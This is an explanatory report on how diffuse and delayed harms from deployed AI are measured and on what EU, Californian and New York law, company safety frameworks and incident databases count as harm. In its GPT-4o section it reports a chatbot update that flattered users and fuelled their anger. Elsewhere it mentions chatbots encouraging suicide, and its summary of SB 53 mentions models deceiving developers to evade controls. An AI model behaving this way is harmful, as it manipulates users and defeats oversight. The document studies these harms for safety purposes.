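# Counting diffuse and delayed harms when judging whether deployed AI is safe

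## What are diffuse and delayed harms?

Diffuse harm is spread across many people, so each person's share is small or hard to notice. Delayed harm appears long after the exposure that caused it. Researchers who study medicines and air pollution find both by comparing rates of illness between groups, because no single patient's history reveals them. The same problem arises for artificial intelligence (AI) now that a few systems reach so many people. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use general-purpose AI in the billions. At that scale, a change in the risk of illness too slight for any user to notice can mean thousands of extra illnesses, or thousands fewer. A rise in illness among users may also have nothing to do with the AI.

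In an invented example, a chatbot has 100 million users. In one year, news reports and lawsuits link twenty deaths to it, each with a name, a date and a chat log. The chatbot also raises its users' chance of developing a certain disorder by 5%. Normally, 2 in every 1,000 people develop the disorder each year, so doctors would expect to diagnose 200,000 new cases among these users without the chatbot and 210,000 with it. Nobody can tell which 10,000 cases the chatbot added. The example assumes the 5% increase, but in reality someone would have to discover it.

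### Acute, statistical, diffuse and delayed harm

The twenty deaths are acute harms. An acute harm is an injury or loss with a known time, a known victim and a traceable cause, which makes it well suited to a lawsuit. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, on October 14, 2026. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found that the complaints' examples centre on physical harm and on conduct that can lead to it, such as encouraging suicide or giving dangerous medical advice. The states also allege harm to critical thinking, which would be much harder to trace to a particular date or victim.

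The 10,000 extra cases are a statistical harm, meaning one that shows up only in rates. Suppose a family doctor has 2,000 patients, all of whom use the chatbot. The doctor would expect four cases of the disorder a year without it, and the chatbot adds one more every five years. Nothing about that extra patient looks unusual. The epidemiologist Rothman (2002) explains in *Measures of Disease Occurrence* why examining individuals more closely does not help much. A person either gets a disease or does not, so we measure risk in a group, as the proportion who fall ill.

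The 10,000 extra cases are about 1 in 21 of the 210,000 patients, but that share is not the chance that the chatbot caused a given patient's case. The *Glossary* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention calls the share the "attributable proportion". Oregon State University's *Appendix 2*, another epidemiology glossary, warns that the measure is misleading, because every case of disease has more than one cause and the shares for all the causes add up to well over 100%. For example, a family history of the disorder, a bad year at work and a nightly chatbot habit may all contribute to one patient's case. The 10,000 is also a difference between two totals, so it would be the same if the chatbot had caused 15,000 cases and prevented 5,000 others.

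Whether the harm is also diffuse depends on what one counts. The risk is very diffuse, since each user carries an extra chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, but the illness itself is concentrated in the 10,000 people who get it. A harm can also be diffuse without being statistical. If the chatbot's maker overcharged every user by ten cents, the total would be $10 million, and the company could identify every victim.

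Now suppose the disorder takes eight years to develop. The harm is then delayed, and its latency, the time between exposure and the first symptoms, is eight years. Even a careful investigator who compared users with non-users after two years would find no difference. By the time the extra cases appeared, the company would probably have replaced the model several times.

None of these labels measures severity. If the disorder were fatal, the 10,000 cases would be severe but still statistical. A user who misses a train because the chatbot gave the wrong departure time has suffered a mild, acute harm. The *Executive Summary* (2023) of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also treats time span, probability, spread and impact as separate ways in which risks vary. Real cases can be hard to classify. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao,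 Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Baltimore-area high school where an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The harm was acute and frightening but involved no bodily injury. The paper also describes a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of attachment to a companion chatbot. That death had a date and a victim, but perhaps no single message in the months before it would have failed a safety test.

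### The terms of measurement

Six terms cover most of the arithmetic.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Contact with a possible cause of harm, such as a conversation with a chatbot or a decision made by an algorithm | A year of use by 100 million people |
| Baseline rate | How often the harm occurs in people without the exposure | 2 per 1,000 people a year |
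| Harm rate | Harms divided by the amount of exposure | 100 extra cases per million users a year |
| Relative risk | The rate of harm among the exposed divided by the baseline rate | 2.1 ÷ 2.0 = 1.05 |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened without the exposure | 200,000 cases |
| Burden | The total harm in a population, which depends on the harm rate, the number exposed and the severity | 10,000 extra cases, weighted by how bad each one is |

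The unit of exposure affects how large a harm rate sounds. If each user holds 100 conversations a year, the harm rate of 100 extra cases per million users becomes one extra case per million conversations. People who never open a chatbot can also be exposed to AI. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) separates personal exposure, which is direct and deliberate use, from ambient exposure, such as when an algorithm ranks someone's news or decides an insurance claim. Ambient exposure makes the baseline rate harder to find because it leaves fewer unexposed people for comparison.

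A relative risk of 1.05 would not be detectable in a small study. Among 10,000 people followed for a year, investigators would expect 20 cases without the chatbot and 21 with it. The increase still matters because the disorder is common and the chatbot has many users.

Extra cases = people exposed × baseline rate × (relative risk − 1)

For the example, this gives 100,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.05, or 10,000 extra cases. If the chatbot instead multiplied the risk of a rare disorder that strikes 2 people in a million by ten, doctors might well notice, but the expected number of cases would rise only from 200 to 2,000. Those 1,800 extra cases are less than a fifth of the number produced by the unnoticeable 5% increase.

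More cases do not always mean a greater burden, though. Suppose the twenty people who die lose 50 years of life each, or 1,000 years in total. If the disorder is temporary and each patient loses the equivalent of a tenth of a healthy year, the 10,000 extra cases also add up to 1,000 years, and the visible and invisible harms are equal. If each patient loses a full healthy year, the invisible harm is ten times as large. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) uses this ordinary idea of risk, which combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be.

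The counterfactual is the hardest of the six to estimate because nobody can observe it. Investigators usually take the baseline rate from a comparison group of non-users and assume that users would have fared the same. That assumption may be wrong, since lonely or anxious people might be both more drawn to the chatbot and more prone to the disorder. If the users' rate without the chatbot would have been 2.1 per 1,000, all 210,000 cases would have happened anyway and the chatbot has caused no net harm. If users are healthier than average and their rate would have been 1.9, the chatbot has added 20,000 cases. With 200,000 expected cases, chance would rarely move the yearly total by more than a thousand, but a 5% error in the assumed baseline is enough to create the entire apparent effect or hide a real one.

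The same test applies to the twenty deaths. Some of those people might have died without the chatbot, and other users may be alive because of it. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want full analyses to subtract any harm that an AI system avoids by displacing other causes of harm. NIST makes the related point that assessing a system that takes over human work requires some measure of how well people did the job before.

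### How a safety judgment can fail

Evidence about a deployed system usually begins with individual accounts. An incident is a recorded event in which someone says that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Each of the twenty deaths is an incident. A spontaneous report is an account of a suspected harm that a patient, doctor or user sends in unprompted, such as a letter telling the company that the chatbot has made the writer's insomnia worse. If such letters rise from five a month to fifty, the company has a signal, which is a pattern that suggests a new harm and calls for investigation. A signal is not proof, since a television programme about chatbots and sleep could cause the same rise. The 10,000 extra cases might produce no incidents, reports or signal. A safety judgment that relies on such evidence can go wrong at four points.

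Some harm never enters a record as AI harm, and delayed treatment after bad chatbot advice is a plausible example. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) announced the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool for consumers. The researchers tested it on 60 written medical cases under 16 sets of conditions. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the tool rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than doctors had, and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent. These results depend partly on the test's design. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) put under-rating at 17% for six models on a set of the study's own cases and prompts, and showed that the figure shifts with the answer format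 even when the medical advice stays the same. Still, if a real user with asthma did wait a day too long, the hospital would record an asthma attack and probably nothing about a chatbot. Nobody would log a needless trip to the clinic as an AI harm either.

In other cases people record the harm but not the denominator, the amount of exposure to divide it by. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, mostly from public incident databases. Their counts show which harms are publicly reported most often. Without the number of children exposed, the counts cannot show how dangerous any system is, and the researchers do not claim otherwise. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count reflects people's readiness to report and the scale of use as well as the harm rate. If deaths linked to the invented chatbot doubled to forty while its users doubled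 to 200 million, headlines would report a worsening problem, but the rate would still be one death per five million users.

A harm may also not have appeared yet. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, so even its earliest users have used it for only about four years. Parikh and colleagues list the effects of chronic AI use on depression and cognition among the unanswered questions, and compare existing short experiments to studying diet by measuring one meal in a laboratory. They also note that no nationally representative survey links AI use to health outcomes. Long use may turn out to be harmless or good for people, but the first four years would look much the same if the harm came later.

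Finally, people can see a warning and give it too little weight. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the automated tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company began to withdraw it three days after completing the release and later described the launch as "the wrong call". The warning probably looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time, since the testers had worried mainly about tone and style. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many users, if any, the update harmed.

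Each of these failures makes the record look better or worse than the truth, and an investigator can't tell which from the record alone. NIST says that being unable to measure an AI system's risk does not mean the risk is either high or low. For the invented chatbot, one linked death per five million users is a correct figure, but it isn't enough to judge whether the chatbot is safe. An investigator would also need to know how much people use the chatbot, how often users develop the disorder, how often the same people would have developed it otherwise, and how severe it is. They would have to keep watching for longer than the latency. Those measurements would give the size of the harm, but people would still have to decide how much harm is acceptable and in exchange for what benefits.

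## What do laws and company safety frameworks count as harm?

Some AI companies now have a legal duty to report harm, and several have published rules for deciding which dangers to test for before a release. Each duty or rule depends on a definition of harm, and three cases help show what these definitions cover. In the first, a user dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot. In the second, the hypothetical chatbot from the previous section raises its users' risk of a common disorder by 5%, adding 10,000 cases a year that nobody can tell apart from the rest. In the third, radiologists who read scans with an AI system for several years gradually get worse at reading them without it.

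### Serious incidents in the European Union

The broadest reporting duty is in the EU's AI Act of 2024. It applies to a "serious incident", a term that Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare with its rivals. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
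- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough. Only the disruption of infrastructure has to be irreversible, and none of the outcomes has to be sudden.

*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, where suspicion of a causal link is enough to trigger the report, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people across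 several member states. A provider that doesn't yet have the full facts may send an incomplete report first.

High-risk systems include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, education and border control. A general chatbot does not automatically qualify. Article 55 separately requires the companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. EU authorities would most likely learn of a suicide after chatbot use through an Article 55 report.

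The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. The rules for listed high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. In the amending law, the EU blamed the delay on late technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up authorities. The amendment left Article 73's starting date unchanged, so the duty to report formally began in August 2026. But it postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so the duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

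Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. According to the amendments on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start will be covered only if its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore use an unchanged scan reader for many years, long enough for its radiologists to lose skill, without the provider having to file a report under the Act. Even with a newer scan reader, if the law treats it as a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental-rights breaches, and injuries fall under medical device law.

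The duty on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the first case. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The duty's wording can exclude even discrete events. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that companies had to report one incident, involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, but may not have to report future ones.

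Companies also lack final guidance on what counts under Article 73. The Act set a deadline of August 2025, but the Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which runs well into 2026, records that the final version had still not appeared. The Commission did issue a reporting template for general-purpose models in November 2025.

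### How far the EU wording stretches

The word "indirectly" matters because AI systems often harm people through a human decision. A patient might die because a doctor relied on a model that missed a tumour, and in the suicide case the decision was the user's own. The EU wording allows for both. A provider would still have to judge whether a causal link was reasonably likely and whether an "incident or malfunctioning" had taken place. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists the draft's examples of incidents and malfunctions, which include misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. A chatbot that encouraged a suicide would fit that list fairly well, but one that gradually replaced a user's friends by being warm and always available might not, because it might have worked as its maker intended.

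The 5% rise is a harder case. Ten thousand extra cases of a serious disorder are serious harm to health on any ordinary reading, and the chatbot has indirectly led to them. But Article 73 ties a report to a causal link with an incident, and here the link can be seen only in the group's overall rate. The start of the 15 days is also unclear. A company might become "aware" when its own analyst first sees a difference in rates or when a journal publishes a study, or it might never become aware. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count incidents when one model's harm spreads across many people. A cautious company could report the 10,000 cases, but another could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

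The fundamental-rights part of the definition is more likely to cover statistical harm, because it requires a breach of the law rather than an injury to an identifiable person. Suppose an AI hiring tool screens 40,000 men and 40,000 equally qualified women, and passes 20% of the men but only 19% of the women. About 400 women have lost an interview, and no one can tell which 400. If the gap amounts to unlawful discrimination, the breach itself is the serious outcome, and the pass rates are evidence of it. This works only where the law already imposes an obligation. Discrimination law gives women a claim to equal treatment in hiring, but it's hard to find a similar obligation to keep radiologists in practice. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the EU definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

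### Monitoring is a separate duty

Incident reporting begins when a company learns that something has gone wrong. Under Article 72 of the Act, providers of high-risk systems must also carry out "post-market monitoring", collecting and analysing data on how a system performs throughout its life. In principle this suits slow harms much better, because a provider could compare its radiologists' unaided accuracy from year to year and see a decline long before a patient died.

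In practice, monitoring under Article 72 mainly checks whether a system still meets the Act's technical requirements, and an AI system that reads scans can meet them all while its users lose skill. The EU originally planned a compulsory template for monitoring plans. The 2026 amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give providers more flexibility.

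Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a similar task under the EU's code of practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Act defines "systemic risk" broadly enough to include harm to public health, but the code singles out four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Measure 3.5 of the code covers monitoring after release. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither Article 72 nor the code specifies how to analyse the data. A company could therefore count complaints without ever comparing users with non-users, and it would be hard to show that it had broken a rule.

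Companies' automated monitors have a similar weakness. They typically scan prompts and answers for forbidden content, so they can catch a dangerous conversation but not a small change in health across all users. Sidhu and colleagues note that providers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, and that finding them depends entirely on reports from the people affected. Such reports don't reveal statistical harm either, because the extra patients have no reason to suspect the chatbot.

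### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

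The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and death or bodily injury results
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

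The fourth kind is reportable before anyone gets hurt, which goes further than the EU definition. The first and third require only one injury. The law therefore covers more than enormous disasters, but only a few ways of causing harm.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident. The risk must be that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident the model must help to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, escape its developer's or user's control, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The single-incident condition probably applies to deaths and injuries as well as property damage, even though it comes straight after the mention of property damage, because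 the list of what the model must do is attached to the same phrase. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also applies the condition to deaths and injuries.

This excludes many harms. If the invented disorder killed 1% of the people who developed it, the chatbot's 10,000 extra cases would lead to 100 extra deaths a year. That is twice the 50-person threshold, but the deaths would not arise from one incident, and the chatbot would not have done anything on the list. Sixty separate suicides would not count as a catastrophe under the law either. A lawyer might argue that a suicide is a death caused by "loss of control" if the chatbot urged the user to die against its developer's instructions. But the phrase more naturally describes a model that its developer can no longer direct or stop, so the suicide is probably not reportable.

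The Legislature chose this narrow scope. Its findings describe incident reporting as a way for the government to respond quickly if a model's new capabilities threaten the public, and they express concern about burdening smaller companies. A short list of alarming events makes sense for that purpose, because officials with a 24-hour hotline can act on a stolen model but could do little overnight about a change in the rate of a disorder. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) had earlier given the state broader advice. It recommended "adverse event" reporting as a way to learn which harms arise in practice, though it left AI's effects on work outside its scope. SB 53's findings repeat the argument that incident reporting helps to monitor AI's effects after release, but the reporting duty covers only the four kinds of event. California also exempts the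 reports from its public records law, so outsiders can't easily check them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 2027. An earlier version tied reportable incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final, amended version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. The two states' laws should therefore lead to the same result in each of the three cases.

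### What the companies track

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to review it at least once a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks. Unlike the reporting laws, these set out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what safeguards it needs if it finds them. The companies revise them often, so the date of each version matters.

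In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set five criteria for the risks it would track. There had to be a plausible route to severe harm, and OpenAI had to be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm had to be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It had to be "net new", meaning people could not already cause it in the same way without advanced AI. It also had to be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning either people would feel it at once or no feasible measure could prevent it from following. Three categories met the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

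One suicide falls far below the severity threshold. The 5% rise might pass it if the disorder were grave enough, but it would probably fail the last criterion because the cases build up gradually and OpenAI could change the model. But if the disorder takes eight years to develop, users will already have had eight years of exposure when the first cases appear, and nobody can undo that exposure. Many later cases may then be inevitable, which sounds close to "irremediable". This makes no practical difference, though, because none of the three tracked categories would lead OpenAI to test for the disorder.

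OpenAI's criteria suggest a sensible reason for the limit. A company can correct a slow harm after release but may be unable to correct the harm from a biological weapon, so the strictest checks before release should address the weapon. This reasoning holds only if someone notices the slow harm, and the framework does not provide for that. OpenAI handles other dangers outside the framework. In the same revision, it removed persuasion from the tracked categories and left it to the company's rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

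Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used a similar scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm did not have to be sudden or irreversible, but an AI model had to cause it directly, and it had to be harm that would not have happened otherwise. As a group, 10,000 extra cases would meet the second condition. The obstacle to counting them is the requirement of direct causation, which also makes the definition narrower than the EU's. Anthropic originally focused on catastrophic harm because more capable models could cause it through deliberate misuse or by acting against their designers' intentions. It has revised the policy several times since. A separate usage policy covers matters such as self-harm, fraud and misinformation.

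Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 comes closest to covering a diffuse harm. It sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. The level for harmful manipulation covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with additional expected harm on a severe scale. The change can happen over many interactions, and "additional expected harm" describes harm as a rate. But the level covers misuse, so a chatbot that made its users ill by accident would not reach it, however many fell ill. Google presents the framework as an addition to its wider safety practices, which cover more ordinary harms.

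| Definition | Suicide after chatbot use | 5% rise in a common disorder | Slow loss of professional skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident | Probably, if the Act covers the system or model and a causal link is reasonably likely | Unclear, because the link shows only in the group | No, unless it leads to a death or another listed outcome, and even then medical device law may apply instead |
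| California and New York critical safety incident | Probably not | No | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No, too small | No, too gradual and outside the tracked categories | No |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | No, too small | Only if it killed thousands and the model was the direct cause | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No, too small | Only if someone misused a model to cause it | No |

A "no" in the table means that the definition does not oblige anyone to report the harm or to hold back a model because of it. A company may still address the problem. For example, OpenAI's pre-release tests cover how a model responds to users who mention suicide.

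### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed such checks but made the model too flattering. According to OpenAI's account, published the following week, the company had combined several changes that each looked helpful alone. One was a new training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

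Before a release, OpenAI ran several kinds of test. The automated evaluations that looked good measured general helpfulness and abilities such as mathematics and coding. Safety evaluations focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. For its most advanced models, OpenAI also checked for the severe risks in its Preparedness Framework, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Finally, a small share of users tried the update in a live comparison with the old version. Their approval was weak evidence of safety, because people tend to approve of a model that flatters them.

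OpenAI gave these results more weight than the expert testers' doubts. It had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It was also studying emotional reliance on the chatbot but had not yet made that research part of its release process. Nobody had measured whether the update changed how users felt or what they did after a conversation.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, user feedback and internal checks had convinced the company there was a problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement and the user comparisons looked good.

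None of the EU, California or New York reporting duties applied in April 2025. OpenAI's update alone would probably not have triggered them, because a model's flattery counts as a serious incident only if it leads to a death or another listed harm. OpenAI acted without waiting for evidence of such harm. It could act within days because the flattery was obvious in a single conversation. If the update had made users slightly more anxious over several months, they might have had nothing to complain about that weekend.

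## What do AI incident databases record and leave out?

Researchers and officials who want to know what harm AI has done often start with a public incident database. Three of the best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. All three rely on what journalists, courts, regulators and members of the public have disclosed, so they don't need companies' cooperation, but they can record a harm only after it becomes public.

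### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began as a spreadsheet. Its slide deck *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) explains why it calls its entries incidents. "Accidents" and "failures" would have left out intended harm, and "hazards" and "threats" were "not event-y".

The same preference for events shapes the editing rules in Atherton and McGregor's (2026) *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. When someone submits a published source, such as a news story or court filing (which the database calls a report), an editor checks whether it describes an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. There must be a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm beyond ordinary inconvenience and adequate evidence. The AI must also have helped to cause the harm, so the editor considers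 whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The editors do not try to settle whether every allegation is true.

When a new report describes an event already in the database, the editor attaches it to the existing entry, so a second news story or a later lawsuit adds a report but not an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives totals of over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident.

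If a report fails the test for an incident, the AI Incident Database may file it as an "issue", its category for alleged harm that has not yet happened or been detected. One example it gives is an article about deepfakes and online relationships that described no specific case. Editors also file a study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying individual events.

Suppose an AIID editor learned of the invented chatbot from the first section. The editor could record each of the twenty deaths as an incident, but a medical study that found the 5% rise would be an issue at most. The causal test works well for a car crash, but no single patient's case of the disorder would pass it, so the database would count none of the 10,000 extra cases as incidents.

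The OECD uses software instead of editors to find and classify incidents, through a process it introduced in November 2024 and describes in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards the events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated stories. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes a summary from three leading articles and compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor to check whether they belong together. The OECD reports about 10 resulting entries a day in one passage and 30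 in another. It does not independently verify the news stories.

The OECD monitor's software adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A suicide that leads to a lawsuit six months later could therefore count twice in the OECD monitor and once in the AI Incident Database (AIID).

AIAAIC accepts submissions from the public, and people review its entries by hand.

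### Does an incident have to be sudden?

AIAAIC's definition is the hardest for a slow harm to meet. As quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, it requires an incident to be "sudden", to be known to the public, to amount to something like a crisis or a disruption, and to have done harm or been capable of doing so. If radiologists lose their skill over several years, that is not a sudden event. AIAAIC may not apply the word strictly, though, since Jiao and colleagues found an entry whose date covers a range of years.

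AIID accepts slower harms if an editor can trace them to identifiable people or decisions. It dates an ongoing episode from the first documented harm. If nobody knows that date, editors may use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, of the article. These rules suit an archive, but they make the dates a poor guide to how long a harm took to appear. If a user fell ill in 2026 after heavy use in 2023, the entry might be dated 2027, when a lawsuit began.

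The OECD's definition is the broadest. It covers "an event, circumstance or series of events" that directly or indirectly harms people's health, including the health of groups, so the 5% rise would fit. But Event Registry supplies the OECD's monitor only with clusters of news stories about particular events, so there is rarely an obvious way for slow circumstances to be included. A study of the 5% rise could enter the monitor if newspapers covered it, but it would probably appear as a single entry, listed alongside individual deepfakes and car crashes.

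### Categories with and without entries

Several groups have built incident taxonomies, most of which cover diffuse harm. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, published in 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, presents one that separates tangible harm, which involves observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm such as discrimination. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur.

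The 10,000 extra cases look like tangible harm that has occurred, because each patient is observably ill. They would still probably fail CSET's definition of AI harm, which requires an entity whose harm "can be directly linked" to an AI system's behaviour, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. An annotator could treat the users as one large entity, but the only evidence of a link would be a difference between two rates. The radiologists' loss of skill would probably count as intangible harm until one of them missed a tumour, and even then the AI might not have been in use that day.

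The MIT AI Risk Repository has two taxonomies, and the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes how they apply to incidents. The causal taxonomy covers whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The chatbot's extra cases would count as caused by AI, unintentional and after deployment. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains, with 24 subdomains in the latest version. The human–computer interaction domain includes overreliance on AI, which fits the radiologists' case well. The extra cases might belong there too, depending on how the chatbot made people ill.

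MIT designed these categories for risks, including risks that nobody has yet recorded as incidents, so a category can go years without an entry. Someone also has to label each incident in the database, and Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any one taxonomy to the whole of AIID. CSET's annotators have labelled 15 incidents in health care and social work, and only seven of those meet CSET's definition of AI harm. We can learn very little from such small numbers about how often AI harms patients.

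An incident list can include a category of harm but have no entries for it. The clearest example is Jiao and colleagues' study of incidents involving children, which lists desensitisation, erosion of trust in public information and lost productivity as possible harms but has no entries for any of them. Some of the zeros may be due to inconsistent labelling. "Anxiety / distress" also had no entries, but a separate label, "emotional distress", had 36.

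A category with many incidents can also mislead. The study gave almost every incident one code for harm to an individual and another for harm to society. For the death of a fourteen-year-old who had used a companion chatbot for months, the social code was "damage to public health". That label was among the most common in the study, but it does not mean anyone measured a change in public health.

### Two studies of recorded incidents

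In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Jiao and colleagues used a similar method to study incidents involving anyone under 18.

| | Li and colleagues | Jiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 499 incidents | 1,331 incidents |
| Sources | AIID and AIAAIC | OECD (1,143), AIAAIC (141) and AIID (47) |
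| Coding by two researchers | Up to two harms and any number of failures per incident | One individual harm, one social harm and one main failure per incident |
| Most common harms | Harm to autonomy, such as impersonation | Harm to dignity and identity (475) and psychological harm (409) |
| Most common failure | Malicious use (198) | Use that broke the norms of its setting, such as a chatbot discussing adult topics with 13-year-olds (398) |

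Li and colleagues left out the OECD monitor because software selects its entries and its definition is broader. When a report did not show whether anyone was harmed, they coded the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong and that the owner suffered badly. This probably overstates the harm in some entries.

Most of the 499 incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system themselves, such as the subject of a deepfake. Li and colleagues suggest that users of generative AI enjoy its benefits at little risk while other people bear most of the harm. This may be true of sudden harms, but the researchers also explain that harms without a single triggering event are unlikely to appear in either database, and that some of these, such as weaker critical thinking, addiction and isolation, may fall mainly on users.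 If such harms are common, users may bear a much larger share of the total harm than they do in the sample.

The researchers chose not to guess at long-term effects. For example, an image generator that copies an artist's work might eventually make human artists' work less valuable, but the researchers coded only the shorter-term harm from the copying.

In the children's study, sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total. Jiao and colleagues warn that this ranking reflects which incidents become public, and is not evidence that sexualisation outweighs emotional dependency. The coding was also uncertain: on a sample of 150 incidents, the two coders' agreement was 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for types of failure, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers conventionally look for more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions.

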